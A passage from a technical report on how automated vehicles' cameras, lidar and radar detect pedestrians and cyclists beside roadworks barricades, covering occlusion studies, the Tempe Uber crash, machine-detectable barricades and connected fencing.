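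The choice of detector made a large difference. The best of the eight missed 5.6 percent of people overall, and its miss rate rose by only about 6 percentage points when a lower-body joint was hidden. The rise was 25 to 34 points for two general-purpose detectors without extra training on pedestrians.

Two studies from 2026 break down their results by how much of the person is hidden. *Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026) used KITTI, a set of daytime driving images from Germany. Liu and colleagues used their car-park videos, and the table shows results for the most precise of their seven detectors. Recall is the share of people found, averaged over several standards of accuracy.

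| Study and measure | Clear view | Partly hidden | Largely or fully hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onyenweaku and colleagues, people missed | 3% | 10% | 27% |
| Liu and colleagues, average precision | 56.0 | 13.4 | 11.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, average recall | 80.2 | 85.3 | 78.1 |

In the Montreal figures, precision fell sharply when people were partly hidden, but recall barely changed. The detector was apparently still finding most people, so false alarms and confusion between its nine categories probably explain more of the drop than missed people do. The last column also includes people in tree shadows, so it doesn't isolate the effect of being partly hidden.

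Onyenweaku and colleagues also tried standard remedies. Training on images with parts masked out raised the score for hard cases in KITTI by about 4 points out of 100, but didn't help on a second dataset. Adding estimated depth made detection worse.

They then used the same depth estimates to recognise when someone was partly hidden. Their method compares the distance implied by the person's height in the image, using the formula above, with the distance to the nearest surface inside the detector's box around the person. If something stands in front of the person, the second distance is shorter. In one image, a pedestrian's height implied a distance of 20.8 metres, while the nearest surface seemed to be 13.6 metres away. Given one largely hidden pedestrian and one in clear view, the method picked the hidden one about 91 percent of the time. With a partly hidden pedestrian instead, it was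 right about 78 percent of the time.

On the example street, the barricade is 31 percent closer than a walker in the middle of the path, similar to the 34 percent gap in that image, so the method might work there. A vehicle could then use the result to treat the person's position as less certain. The method would work poorly for someone leaning on the barricade, because the two distances would be almost equal, and it can't help with people the detector misses.

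People on a path also hide each other. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) distinguishes people hidden by objects, people hidden by other people, and people hidden by both. A family walking in single file behind a barricade would fall into the third category. A detector could have a good average score and still regularly miss a child in the middle of the line.

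### Mesh, metal and darkness

Mesh fencing is harder to assess than a solid panel because the sensors pick up part of the fence and part of the person. Some lidar pulses hit the wires and others pass through to the body, so the points are split between the two. In a camera image, the mesh puts a regular pattern over the outline the detector has learned to recognise. Both effects would depend on the mesh size and the viewing angle. At a shallow angle, such as from a car approaching along the path, the gaps look narrower and the fence hides more of the person.

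Large metal objects are mainly a problem for radar. An excavator or a steel plate reflects far more radio energy than a person does, so its echo can hide the person's. Radar measures speed only towards or away from the sensor, which helps it distinguish someone walking along the path at 4 feet per second from stationary metal. Speed does not help when the person is standing still, and it helps very little when they step sideways into the lane.

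Low sun or oncoming headlights can wash out parts of a camera image, and darkness removes detail from all of it. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight camera detectors on street images. The detectors missed 18.8 percent of adults by day and 37.7 percent at night. Lidar supplies its own light, and on the German motorway it detected barriers slightly better at night than by day. That result doesn't show how well it detects a person behind the barrier.

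### Reflective clothing

People at roadworks often wear reflective clothing so that drivers can see them, but it can make them harder for some cameras to detect. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, tested this on three 2023 cars with automatic emergency braking. That is a driver-assistance system, so the results don't show how an automated vehicle with lidar would perform.

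In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove each car at 40 km/h (25 mph) towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road at night. The dummy wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips placed to show how a person's body moves. Lighting at the crossing was 0, 10 or 20 lux. The cars used low beams for every combination of clothing and lighting, and high beams in one extra condition with the dummy in black and no street lighting.

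| Car | Trials with a collision | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 84% | Did not slow |
| Mazda CX-5 | 88% | Did not slow |
| Subaru Forester | 2% | Avoided the dummy in all but one run |

The Subaru failed only with the strips at 10 lux, but still slowed by more than 80 percent, according to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025). Better lighting didn't always help the other cars. Under brighter lamps, the Mazda slowed more when the dummy wore black but less when it wore white.

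Kidd and Spivey suggest that the hardware may be inadequate or that the software may not handle changes in a pedestrian's appearance well. The problem is avoidable, since the Subaru avoided it with the same dummy in the same clothes. But the tests had no barricade or reflective sheeting of the kind found at roadworks, and the dummy was crossing in the open.

### Age, skin tone and disability

Children are much harder to detect than adults. Li and colleagues' eight detectors missed, on average, 43.9 percent of children and 23.8 percent of adults. The gap remained in the better detectors, one of which missed only 5.2 percent of adults but 26.1 percent of children. At night, the average miss rate for children rose to 63.2 percent.

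Li and colleagues suspect that size is the main reason, because children take up fewer pixels. Their sample had only 591 children among more than 20,000 people with age labels. It also left out anyone who was substantially hidden, so the results probably understate the problem behind barricades, which hide a larger share of a child's body than of an adult's.

The evidence on skin tone is less consistent. Among 3,513 people in American street images, the same detectors missed 30.2 percent of those with light skin and 29.7 percent of those with dark skin, which was not a statistically significant difference. Five of the eight detectors missed a larger share of people with light skin, but only three of those five differences were statistically significant. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 2.8 percent lower precision for people with darker skin in low light. The differences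 in both studies were much smaller than the one between children and adults.

How well detectors recognise disabled people depends on the mobility aid. The most precise detector in Liu and colleagues' tests scored 72.2 for people in self-propelled wheelchairs, 44.1 for pedestrians without an aid and only 8.8 for people with canes. Wheelchairs are large and distinctive, but canes are thin, and detectors often labelled people using them as pedestrians without an aid. This is less dangerous than missing the person, though the vehicle might then expect them to move faster than they can.

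The wheelchair score may not apply to cameras on cars. The volunteers were graduate students acting as wheelchair users, and the camera was on a 4-metre pole, high enough to see over a barricade. From a car's lower viewpoint, a barricade can more easily hide a seated person. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (2025), a review of camera systems for vulnerable road users, reports that these systems can miss wheelchair users or mistake them for small vehicles or fixed obstacles. *Semantic-Drive* (2025) reports that standard detectors often label wheelchair users as pedestrians or cyclists.

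Suitable training data is scarce. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes an earlier dataset of more than 17,000 images of people with mobility aids, all taken indoors in places such as hospitals. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could recognise different kinds of wheelchair in 467 photographs. The software did well on clear images but worse on strongly blurred ones.

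### Cyclists, riding and on foot

Many street datasets used for training also contain relatively few cyclists, according to the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025). Tsinghua-Daimler, a dataset made for detecting cyclists, limits its training labels to riders who are less than 10 percent hidden. On a diverted shared path, a 36-inch barricade would hide roughly the lowest 0.5 metres of a cyclist from a roof camera, which is most of both wheels and well over 10 percent of the rider's height. Without the wheels, the cyclist would look something like a pedestrian moving at an unusual speed.

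Detection results broken down by how much of the person is hidden are harder to find for cyclists than for pedestrians. *Objective Bicycle Occlusion Level Classification using a Deformable Parts-Based Model* (2025) proposes a way to grade how much of a bicycle is hidden, which would make such tests easier to compare. As a rough baseline, both of Cao and colleagues' detectors missed 46 percent of bicycles, although the bicycle class includes parked ones.

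Cyclists who dismount are another difficulty, because a person pushing a bicycle has features of both a pedestrian and a cyclist. Datasets also differ in how riders and bicycles are labelled. Arbez and colleagues label them separately, while a single cyclist label in the Tsinghua-Daimler dataset can cover a rider, a passenger and the bicycle. The label matters because software often uses it to predict where the person will go next.

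### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road with no roadworks in Tempe, Arizona. The main account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

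The car had lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and none of them reported a fault. It was travelling at about 44 mph when radar first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then repeatedly changed its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
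| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software changed her label, it erased her tracking history and started again as if she had just appeared, even though it had several seconds of evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. When a label lasted long enough to produce a prediction, the software predicted that anything labelled a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane.

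The software never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to her being away from a marked crossing, since the design made no allowance for people crossing elsewhere. Even with the correct label, the software might not have predicted that she would cross, because it gave pedestrians away from a crossing no explicit goal. It could sometimes predict that they would cross if it had tracked them continuously as pedestrians.

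The software identified the danger only 1.2 seconds before the crash, then held back braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay to avoid hard braking for false alarms. The system was also not designed to brake hard to make an unavoidable crash less severe. The car hit her at about 39 mph.

The human operator was supposed to intervene, but she had been looking down towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate safety culture, weak state oversight, and the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber's setup also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other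 three.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay and allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash. When Uber simulated the same crash with newer software, the system classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and the car braked in time. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash it already understood, and the woman was not behind a barricade.

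Everyone on an encroaching path is in a mapped traffic lane, usually away from a crossing, so the old assumptions would apply to all of them. Software like Uber's 2018 version would predict that someone labelled as a bicycle would continue along the lane. That would look right while the person kept walking along the path, so ordinary driving might not reveal the error, which would matter only when someone turned towards the car. The software would treat someone labelled "other" as stationary and ignore them unless they were directly in the way.

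Keeping the tracking history would help only after the car has detected the person. On the example street, a walker in the middle of the path who steps through a gap in the barricades at 4 feet per second reaches the side of a passing car's path in about 1.25 seconds, almost exactly the time the Tempe car had left when its software identified the danger. If the barricade hid the walker until that step, the car would have no earlier movement to use to predict the walker's path, and whether it could stop would depend largely on its speed before the walker appeared.

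## Can barricades be made easier for machines to detect?

An automated car that can't detect a pedestrian behind a barricade may still detect the barricade and could slow down because of it. A machine-detectable barricade has a shape, surface or markings that help cameras, lidar or radar recognise it more reliably. How such a design would affect each sensor is fairly easy to work out, but tests are scarce, and the ones described here cover road markings, vehicles or roadworks without pedestrians.

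### What the American manual advises

Part 5 of the MUTCD is FHWA's advice on making roads easier for automated vehicles to interpret. California's transport department, Caltrans, publishes a version with state amendments. Under Caltrans' *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* (2026), agencies don't have to follow any of this advice. The definition of an automated vehicle also includes driver assistance. FHWA reasons that driving systems have a limited ability to fill in gaps between one device and the next, and that they struggle to interpret temporary devices, among other things.

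Caltrans' *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026) lists the specific measures. The effects in this table are inferences from how the sensors work.

| Measure | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider retroreflective material on channelizing devices | Larger bright patch at night | Strong returns from a larger area | Little effect |
| Closer spacing of those devices | Smaller gaps in the row | More devices in each sweep | More echoes, if the devices contain metal |
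| Consistent type, spacing and height of signs | Signs match what the software has learned | Signs appear at a predictable height | Little effect |
| Continuous markings where works begin and lanes shift | An unbroken line to follow | A line, if the paint returns more light than the road | None |
| Removal of old markings | One false line fewer | One false line fewer | None |
| Vertical separation of cycle lanes | A shape above the road surface | Points above the road surface | An echo, if the objects reflect radio waves |

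Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source. It looks bright to a camera at night because the headlights are close to the camera, and it looks bright to lidar day and night because the laser and its detector sit together. A return that is too strong can overload the detector and create false points around the object. If a barricade stands next to a 60-inch path, some of those points could appear where people walk.

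FHWA says agencies "should consider" most of these measures, which is weaker than saying they "should" adopt them. It states only that vertical separation can help sensors, without recommending it. The advice to remove old markings covers only long-term work, meaning jobs of more than three days. On a shorter job, the example street could keep its old lane lines and still follow Part 5.

Two other suggestions would help with the cyclist on that street. Agencies should consider signs that warn of a cycle lane ending and of bicycles merging. They should also consider the refresh rate of electronic signs, since a camera can capture a flickering arrow board at a moment when it is unlit. But the roadworks advice doesn't mention pedestrians.

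To accommodate automated vehicles, Austin, Texas, now requires more cones and temporary signs in places where it would once have used a person to direct traffic. At a meeting summarised in U.S. DOT's *Automated Driving System-Work Zones Technical Peer Exchange* (2024), a city official reported that commercial operators struggle with people directing traffic by hand.

### Lidar beams on a post, a panel and a rail

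Lidar beams spread out with distance, so a narrow object far away may catch very few of them. If neighbouring beams are 0.1 degrees apart horizontally, the gap between them at distance d is

d × tan(0.1°)

At 50 metres, the columns of points are about 9 cm apart, so a single sweep places one or two columns on a post 15 cm wide. The table gives the number of columns for three objects that face the car.

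| Object | At 25 m | At 50 m | At 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post, 15 cm wide | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 |
| Panel, 60 cm wide | 13 or 14 | 6 or 7 | 3 or 4 |
| Rail across the closed 11-foot lane | 76 or 77 | 38 or 39 | 19 or 20 |

With one or two columns, software has little to distinguish a post from a sapling or a thin sign pole. Six or seven are enough to estimate a panel's width. The rail shows that the whole lane is blocked, so the software doesn't have to join separate objects into a line. FHWA's stopping sight distance at 30 mph is 200 feet (61 metres), so a driver should have seen the closure before the 50-metre point.

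A barricade's height also affects how many beams hit it. If the rows of beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically, they are about 17 cm apart at 50 metres. One or two rows would hit an 8-inch rail, and five or six would hit a solid 36-inch barricade.

A rail that runs along the path is harder for lidar to detect because the car approaches it almost end-on. On the example street, the rail is about 1.7 metres to the side of the lidar, so neighbouring beams hit it about 2.6 metres apart at a distance of 50 metres and 0.4 metres apart at 20 metres. At 50 metres, 15 cm posts spaced 3 metres apart already overlap in the lidar's view. A continuous rail therefore helps most at closer range, where gaps appear between the posts and the car's planner might treat one as a way through.

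These counts assume that every beam that hits the object produces a return, but beams that hit a dark or dirty surface may not. Software that combines several lidar sweeps gets more points than the table shows. At ten sweeps a second, a car travelling at 30 mph moves 1.3 metres between sweeps. The results from the German motorway, where lidar detected barriers far better than a camera did, are consistent with this, but that study didn't compare barrier designs.

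### The Pennsylvania demonstration

Pennsylvania's transport department, PennDOT, tested machine-detectable equipment at roadworks laid out for motor traffic. It received $8.4 million in federal money to find out whether better visibility, connectivity and mapping help automated vehicles get through work zones. PennDOT's *Deployment Plan for the Safe Integration of Automated Vehicles into Work Zones* (2022) describes the test's design.

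To improve visibility, the paint company PPG was to supply special coatings for road markings and "work zone objects" (traffic control devices, workers and vehicles). To improve connectivity, the team planned to use radio units at the roadside and on some of those objects. The third measure was a detailed map of each site as the crew had built it. Carnegie Mellon University supplied the car, a Cadillac SRX with cameras, radar and lidar. It carried a safety driver and a second person to monitor it (Kopko and Rhone, 2021, *Concept of Operations*).

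The team chose 19 layouts and proposed testing each with and without the coatings, the roadside radio, the map and daylight, in every combination. That gives 16 combinations per layout, or 304 tests. Every coated run would have an uncoated twin with the same layout, map, radio and lighting, making 152 pairs. This is a strong design because it can separate the effect of the coatings from the effects of the other three factors. It can also show whether the coatings help only at night, or only when the car has no map.

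The 304 tests were only an example, since early trials were to decide which factors deserved full testing. *Testing Plan for the Safe Integration of Automated Vehicles into Work Zones* (Beers, Rasbach and Petrie, 2022) describes four stages: initial experiments, simulation, a closed track and a limited number of public roads. The layouts included shoulder work, lane shifts, detours, temporary signals and motorway ramps. None was a temporary walking or cycling path, so even complete results wouldn't cover a barricade with people behind it.

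Kopko and Rhone estimated that each hour of data from the mapping van would take about 10 hours to process. A single street would take only minutes to record, but processing could still add a delay of an hour or two, which matters on a job that lasts a day. The team also planned to map each site again after the test runs and repeat the process if many barrels had moved.

Public accounts of the results cover driving in much more detail than coatings. U.S. DOT's *PennDOT Tests Safe the Integration of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* describes a round of track tests with two layouts: a closure that shifted traffic by two lanes and a shared lane with a temporary signal. The team ran both layouts with and without direct radio messages. The abstract of a later study of Pennsylvania's layouts by Sahu and colleagues doesn't mention coatings. Penn State's *Project activity by topic*, on the project website,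 still has "To be added" beside the coating tests and results. A comparison of coated and uncoated runs would belong in the final report listed on PennDOT's project page.

At the 2024 meeting, the Penn State researchers reported that the team hadn't been able to rely on signs at night or in bad weather and had relied more on the detailed map and radio messages. This finding concerns signs rather than barricades, but FHWA recommends considering wider reflective material for the same conditions.

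### Coatings, codes and radar reflectors

Most automotive lidar uses near-infrared light, which people can't see, so an object's visible colour doesn't reliably indicate how much lidar light it reflects. PPG is developing paints to make vehicles and infrastructure easier for radar and lidar to detect, according to its *Autonomous Coatings*. A coating that reflects near-infrared light could make a dark barricade easier for lidar to detect without changing its visible colour.

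Several American states have tried orange road markings at roadworks so that drivers can tell the temporary lines from the old ones. *Orange Markings in Work Zones*, a trade article in Roads & Bridges, cites a European study in which lidar detected orange markings better than white or yellow ones. Lidar doesn't measure colour, so the advantage presumably came from how the materials reflected infrared, and another manufacturer's orange paint might not have the same advantage.

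Researchers at the Texas A&M Transportation Institute have laid out markings ranging from almost new to inadequate and measured how well a car's cameras detect them, according to Roads & Bridges' *A clear line of sight*. They are also looking for measures that match machine vision better than the traditional reflectivity test. When Florida's transport department asked companies about classifying markings in December 2023, it got three responses and concluded there was no decisive numerical method. Companies typically classify markings as low, medium or high. Without a standard, an agency that wanted machine-detectable barricades would have trouble writing a measurable requirement into its contract.

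A coded marking could identify the barricade directly, for example as the edge of a footpath. The only binding rule in Part 5 is that any machine-readable graphic on a sign must be invisible to people and must not make the sign harder for them to read. A manufacturer could meet this rule with a pattern that appears only in infrared, but the vehicle would need an infrared camera. The rule mentions only signs, and Part 5 has no equivalent rule for barricades.

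Reading distance is the main technical limit on using machine-readable codes on barricades. The smallest standard QR code is 21 squares across, so each square on a 60 cm panel would be 2.9 cm wide. If software needs at least two pixels per square, a wide-angle camera with a focal length of 950 pixels could read the code only within about 14 metres, which a car at 30 mph covers in about a second. A simpler code with six squares across would be readable at about 47 metres. It would hold much less information, but probably enough for "footpath behind". The panel would also have to face the traffic, since a code on the side of a barricade that runs along the lane would appear too narrow to read from a distance.

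For radar, the obvious aid is a corner reflector, which consists of three metal plates at right angles that send radio waves back the way they came. The strength of its echo, expressed as an area, is at most

σ = 4πa⁴ / 3λ²

where a is the length of the edges at which the plates meet and λ is the radar's wavelength, about 3.9 mm for a typical car radar. A reflector with 5 cm edges has a value of about 1.7 square metres. Doubling the edges to 10 cm multiplies that by sixteen, to roughly 28. A pedestrian's value is generally below 1 square metre. A reflector small enough to fit inside a plastic barricade could therefore produce a stronger echo than the person behind it and hide them from radar, much as a steel plate can.

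### Whether anyone is behind the barricade

The main objection to all these designs is that detecting a barricade doesn't show whether a person is behind it. Suppose walkers reach the example street's path at random, one a minute on average, and each takes 50 seconds to walk along it. The chance that the path is empty at any moment is e^(−50/60), or about 43 percent. With one walker every ten minutes, it rises to about 92 percent. The barricades look the same in all these cases, so the vehicle still needs to detect the people.

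Even so, recognising a barricade can help a vehicle's software predict that people may be nearby. The Uber software in the Tempe crash did not allow for pedestrians away from a crossing. Software that recognised a footpath barricade could allow for them before detecting anyone. It could also use the barricade's position and height to calculate how much of the path is hidden from its sensors. For both uses, the software must distinguish a barricade along a footpath from one around a building site. Agencies could help by reserving one type of barricade for footpaths, because a type that also closes off trenches and machinery is much weaker evidence that people are nearby.

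Measures that make barricades easier to detect can also hide people. Seen from an approaching car, a row of separate posts or panels blocks roughly this fraction of the view behind it:

(w × x) / (s × y)

Here w is the width of each device, s the spacing between devices, x the distance ahead at which the line of sight crosses the row, and y the sideways distance from the sensor to the row. For a walker 29 metres ahead in the middle of the path, the line of sight crosses the row about 20 metres ahead. Posts 15 cm wide and 3 metres apart block about 59 percent of the view at that point. Halving the spacing or replacing the posts with 60 cm panels raises the result above 1, so the row blocks the whole view up to its own height.

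FHWA suggests spacing the devices more closely, and wider reflective material may require wider devices. Both changes make the row easier to detect, but at this distance they can also close the gaps through which a sensor might have seen the walker's legs. At night, bright sheeting may also make the person behind it appear darker if it causes the camera to reduce its exposure.

### Cane users, drivers and machines

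A barricade beside a footpath also has to work for people using the path, and a feature that helps one group may not help another.

| Feature | Cane user | Driver | Automated vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous edge near the ground | Essential for following the path | Easy to overlook from a distance | A continuous line at close range, but it hides feet and wheels |
| Reflective sheeting | No benefit | Bright under headlights | Helps cameras at night and lidar at any time |
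| Tall solid panel | No benefit above the range of the cane | Easy to see, but hides people | More lidar points, but hides people |
| Infrared code | No benefit | No effect | Identifies the barricade at short range |
| Radar reflector | No benefit | No effect | A stronger echo that may mask a person's |

The requirements conflict less than they might appear to in the table. A cane user needs a solid edge close to the ground, and a purpose-made barricade also has a handrail, but the space between them does not have to be solid. A barricade with a low solid board, a reflective top rail and an open middle would serve the cane user and give lidar two continuous lines to detect. It would also leave part of each person visible, including most of a child's upper body. The open middle would reduce the number of lidar points, so the board and rail would need good reflective surfaces to compensate.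 This compromise is reasonable in principle, but it needs testing with real sensors and with people who use canes.

An agency might still choose a solid panel to keep debris off the path or to stop children from climbing through. Keeping the panel close to the minimum height would then leave more of each person visible.

### Dirt, displacement and lookalikes

Barricades at roadworks get dirty quickly. Light crosses any film of dirt on reflective sheeting twice, on the way in and on the way out, so if the film lets through 70 percent each time, only 49 percent of the signal returns. Defects can also be present from the start. At the 2024 meeting, a Penn State researcher raised the problem of road markings whose documentation specified glass beads, which make paint reflective, but whose readings showed none. A daytime visual inspection could easily miss this.

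Lidar could help with inspections as well as driving. In Massachusetts, MassDOT's *A Pavement Marking Inventory and Retroreflectivity Condition Assessment Method Using Mobile LiDAR* examined whether lidar on a moving vehicle could assess the condition of road markings. An agency could try a similar method for barricades, though a survey every few months would miss most short jobs.

Wind, passing vans and workers also move barricades or knock them over, and better sheeting doesn't prevent this. If a barricade slides 20 inches into the example street's 11-foot lane, about 9 feet 4 inches remain. A vehicle that detects it accurately can avoid hitting it, but may also treat it as the intended edge of the lane and shift towards oncoming traffic. If a barricade falls flat, lidar has much less of it to detect, and a cane user can no longer follow it along the edge of the path.

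Barricades and similar fencing don't always mark active roadworks. Contractors leave barricades stacked on verges, and restaurants and street events use similar fencing. A vehicle that treated every barricade as the edge of a footpath would slow down for all of them. FHWA advises agencies to remove devices they no longer need and to consider a sign marking the end of the works.

However, clearing the site may not be enough. The Austin official described a collision in which an automated vehicle tried to avoid a lane closed for roadworks after the works had ended and the lane had reopened. The meeting summary doesn't give the reason. If the vehicle was relying on stored information about the closure, removing every cone wouldn't have helped, and it would have needed an update that the lane was open.

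## Can connected fencing warn the vehicle in time?

Connected fencing is fencing, barricades or cones with electronics that send vehicles or a data service information about their position, their state or the presence of people. It could give vehicles updates that an ordinary barricade can't, such as when a lane has reopened. Engineers have built and tested most of the parts separately, but fencing that detects people on a public path and alerts automated vehicles to them is still a proposal, as no published account describes it in use. The results below come from studies of road workers and ordinary junctions, and from simulations.

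### Three messages

A connected fence could send three messages that go out of date at very different rates: there are works on this street, their boundary runs along this line, and a person is on the path now.

| Message | Goes out of date | Through a cloud feed | Through V2X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works exist here | Within hours or days | An agency publishes its closure record, which reaches the vehicle's map | A roadside radio broadcasts the closure |
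| The boundary runs here | When someone moves a barricade | Devices report their positions to the feed | A roadside radio broadcasts the outline |
| A person is here now | Within about a second | Usually too slow | A roadside radio or the person's own device broadcasts the position |

USDOT's *ITS for Work Zones* (2021) describes the cloud route, in which road agencies collect data on their works and publish it in a common format, and mapping companies then deliver it to road users. The receiver has to request new data at intervals. If it did so once a minute, a car at 30 mph would travel about 800 metres between updates. A person who takes 50 seconds to walk the example street's path could start and finish between two updates and never appear in the data.

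V2X means radio messages sent directly between vehicles and roadside equipment, other vehicles or people's devices, without going through a server. In American systems, a traveller information message describes closures, a personal safety message gives one person's position, and a sensor data-sharing message lists objects that someone else's sensors have detected. Vehicles also broadcast their position and speed in basic safety messages, which roadside equipment can use to warn workers.

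### What the feeds can describe

The Work Zone Data Exchange is the American format for live data about roadworks. It was created because every agency stored its data differently, which made it expensive for carmakers and navigation companies to use. According to USDOT, version 4.2, published in February 2023, was the last before the exchange became a formal standard. Its successor is the *Connected Work Zones Implementation Guide and Standard* (2024) from AASHTO, ITE and NEMA, which are associations of state highway officials, transport engineers and electrical manufacturers.

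A feed can describe a closed pavement, because the exchange's lane types include sidewalks and bicycle lanes and the new standard is designed to be compatible with the exchange. The standard's list of data needs also covers lane closures, tapers, speed limits and the position of devices, but it has no entry for a temporary walking or cycling path. The entries under its heading for vulnerable road users cover only the presence, activity and position of workers, not members of the public on the path.

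On the example street, a feed could report that the pavement and the kerb lane are both closed. It could report the same closures whether people were walking in the kerb lane or the agency had sent everyone across the road and filled the lane with machinery, so an automated vehicle that inferred people were walking in the lane might be wrong.

Other formats could fill part of this gap. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics has a specification for mapping pavements, cycle routes and shared paths, with a separate file for events. A vehicle that read only the roadworks feed would receive none of this data. European V2X lane types include pedestrian and cycle lanes, according to documentation from ROS, an open-source robotics project. A vehicle could use these types to identify the space behind a barricade as a path, but not to detect whether anyone is on it.

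Few organisations have tested the new standard. For the *Connected Work Zone Implementation Guide and Standard v01.00 Validation Report*, Insignares and Gonzales (2026) received six survey replies and tested two live feeds, one from Colorado's transport department and one from the equipment maker Ver-Mac. Three of the six organisations used location markers, devices that report a point such as the start of the works. Only Caltrans reported using roadside radio units. Ver-Mac pointed out that the device feed can't show the location of equipment without electronics. On most streets today, that would include every barricade along the path.

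### Smart cones and vests

The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute has built the closest thing to a connected fence, but it protects road workers. The institute's *UTC Project Information Form* (2021) describes a vest that reports its wearer's position, a cone that reports its own position, and a base station that communicates with both. Several cones along the edge of the works form a "virtual fence".

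Each device calculates its position from satellite signals. The base station measures the error in those signals and sends out corrections. The vests send back their corrected positions every 0.1 to 1 second, and the base station checks whether each worker is inside the boundary. If a worker gets too close to the edge, the vest flashes, buzzes and vibrates. The base station also sends workers' positions to a cloud server and broadcasts them as personal safety messages to connected vehicles up to 500 metres away.

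Roofigari-Esfahan, White and colleagues (2021), in *Development of a Connected Smart Vest for Improved Roadside Work Zone Safety*, reported an average position error of about 2 cm with corrections. They tried the vest on two workers at a highway site. They concluded that the software needed to recognise what a worker was doing to avoid false alarms, and that it couldn't yet do this accurately enough.

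Talledo Vilela, Mollenhauer and colleagues (2022), in *Smart Work Zone System*, added the cones and found larger errors in more difficult locations. Near buildings, the average error was 30 to 40 cm. At a live site in Wise County, Virginia, hills and a concrete wall left the base station with four satellites instead of the usual eight or nine, so it couldn't produce corrections, and its own position was accurate only to about 1.5 metres. A narrow street between tall buildings could block satellites similarly. The workers liked the idea of the vests, but false alerts made it hard to demonstrate any benefit. The team gave no rate for false or missed alerts.

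The vest would not suit a public path even if everyone agreed to wear one. The first version gave a low-level warning within 2 metres of the boundary, or within 1 metre in the field test. A walker in the middle of a 60-inch (1.52-metre) path is 0.76 metres from either edge, so the vest would warn everyone all the time.

The cones are more promising for the public, because they can mark the boundary without anyone having to wear anything, but their software would need some work. It finds the centre of the group of cones, sorts the cones by their angle around that centre, and joins them in order. This works for a rectangle, but on an L-shaped path around a street corner, the software could join the two ends directly and enclose ground outside the path. Talledo Vilela and colleagues also warn that the outline may be wrong if one cone stops transmitting or if a spare cone is switched on nearby.

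The National Academies' *Modern Solutions to Safe and Efficient Work Zone Travel* (2025) rates such technologies from 0, for an experimental concept, to 3, for a commercial product. The smart vest scores 1, as do systems that determine the layout of the roadworks and those that send it to connected and automated vehicles. The Work Zone Data Exchange scores 2, the rating for technologies in field pilot tests.

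### Roadside sensors that detect anyone

Most pedestrians and cyclists carry nothing that sends V2X messages, and they are not expected to. Traffic Technology Today gives this as the reason for a test at the University of Michigan's Mcity site, where video and lidar sensors located people and a radio broadcast their positions. A sensor on a pole beside an encroaching path could do the same for everyone on it, including children and people without phones. It could also be mounted high enough to detect people behind a barricade that blocks a car's cameras.

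FHWA's *Enhancing Vulnerable Road User Safety at Signalized Intersections Through Cooperative Perception* (2024) tested roadside warnings to vehicles in simulation, at a junction without roadworks. Heavy vehicles hid a pedestrian from an approaching automated car. A roadside lidar detected the pedestrian, and a radio sent the position to the car about ten times a second. Without these messages, the car hit the pedestrian in all 48 runs. With them, it hit the pedestrian once and had five near misses.

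FHWA chose speeds likely to cause a collision or near miss without the messages, so the 98 percent reduction applies only to situations designed to be dangerous. The simulated radio also lost no messages and added no delay. Even so, the car tracked the pedestrian poorly. The messages were accurate to within 14 cm, but the software that turned them into a track added an error of up to about 2 metres in most runs. On average, it had no track for 20 to 50 percent of the time the pedestrian was moving. Processing took up to 0.2 seconds.

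In the one collision, a few small faults used up the available time. The car's target speed was 13.4 metres per second, or 30 mph, the same as the limit on the example street. The pedestrian started walking 3.6 seconds before impact. The car's software first wrongly predicted the car's speed, then briefly lost part of its planned route. The car started to stop, but one message left out the pedestrian, so the software dropped the pedestrian's track and took 0.3 seconds to confirm a new one. The car braked hard with 1.2 seconds left and hit the pedestrian at about 9 mph.

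FHWA has since tried the method with real equipment. In October 2025, it reported that detections from a roadside thermal sensor reached a stationary car's driving system in less than 6.5 milliseconds on average, not counting the time needed to detect the person. FHWA's *Perception Sharing for Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Using Sensor-Data-Sharing Messages* describes a live demonstration in Atlanta in which a moving car yielded smoothly to a pedestrian hidden by an emergency vehicle. Tests with delay, lost messages and sensor errors are still to come.

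Calibrating and checking roadside sensors is harder at temporary sites. FHWA's researchers found that the system's performance depended largely on careful calibration of the roadside sensor. New York City found that thermal detection needs to be checked locally, especially where traffic is complex (USDOT, *Local Validation and Evaluation of Pedestrian Detection Using Thermal Imaging Technology is Needed*, 2022). A permanent junction needs this work only occasionally, but a contractor who puts up a path for a single day would have to do it that morning.

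### Delay and position on the example street

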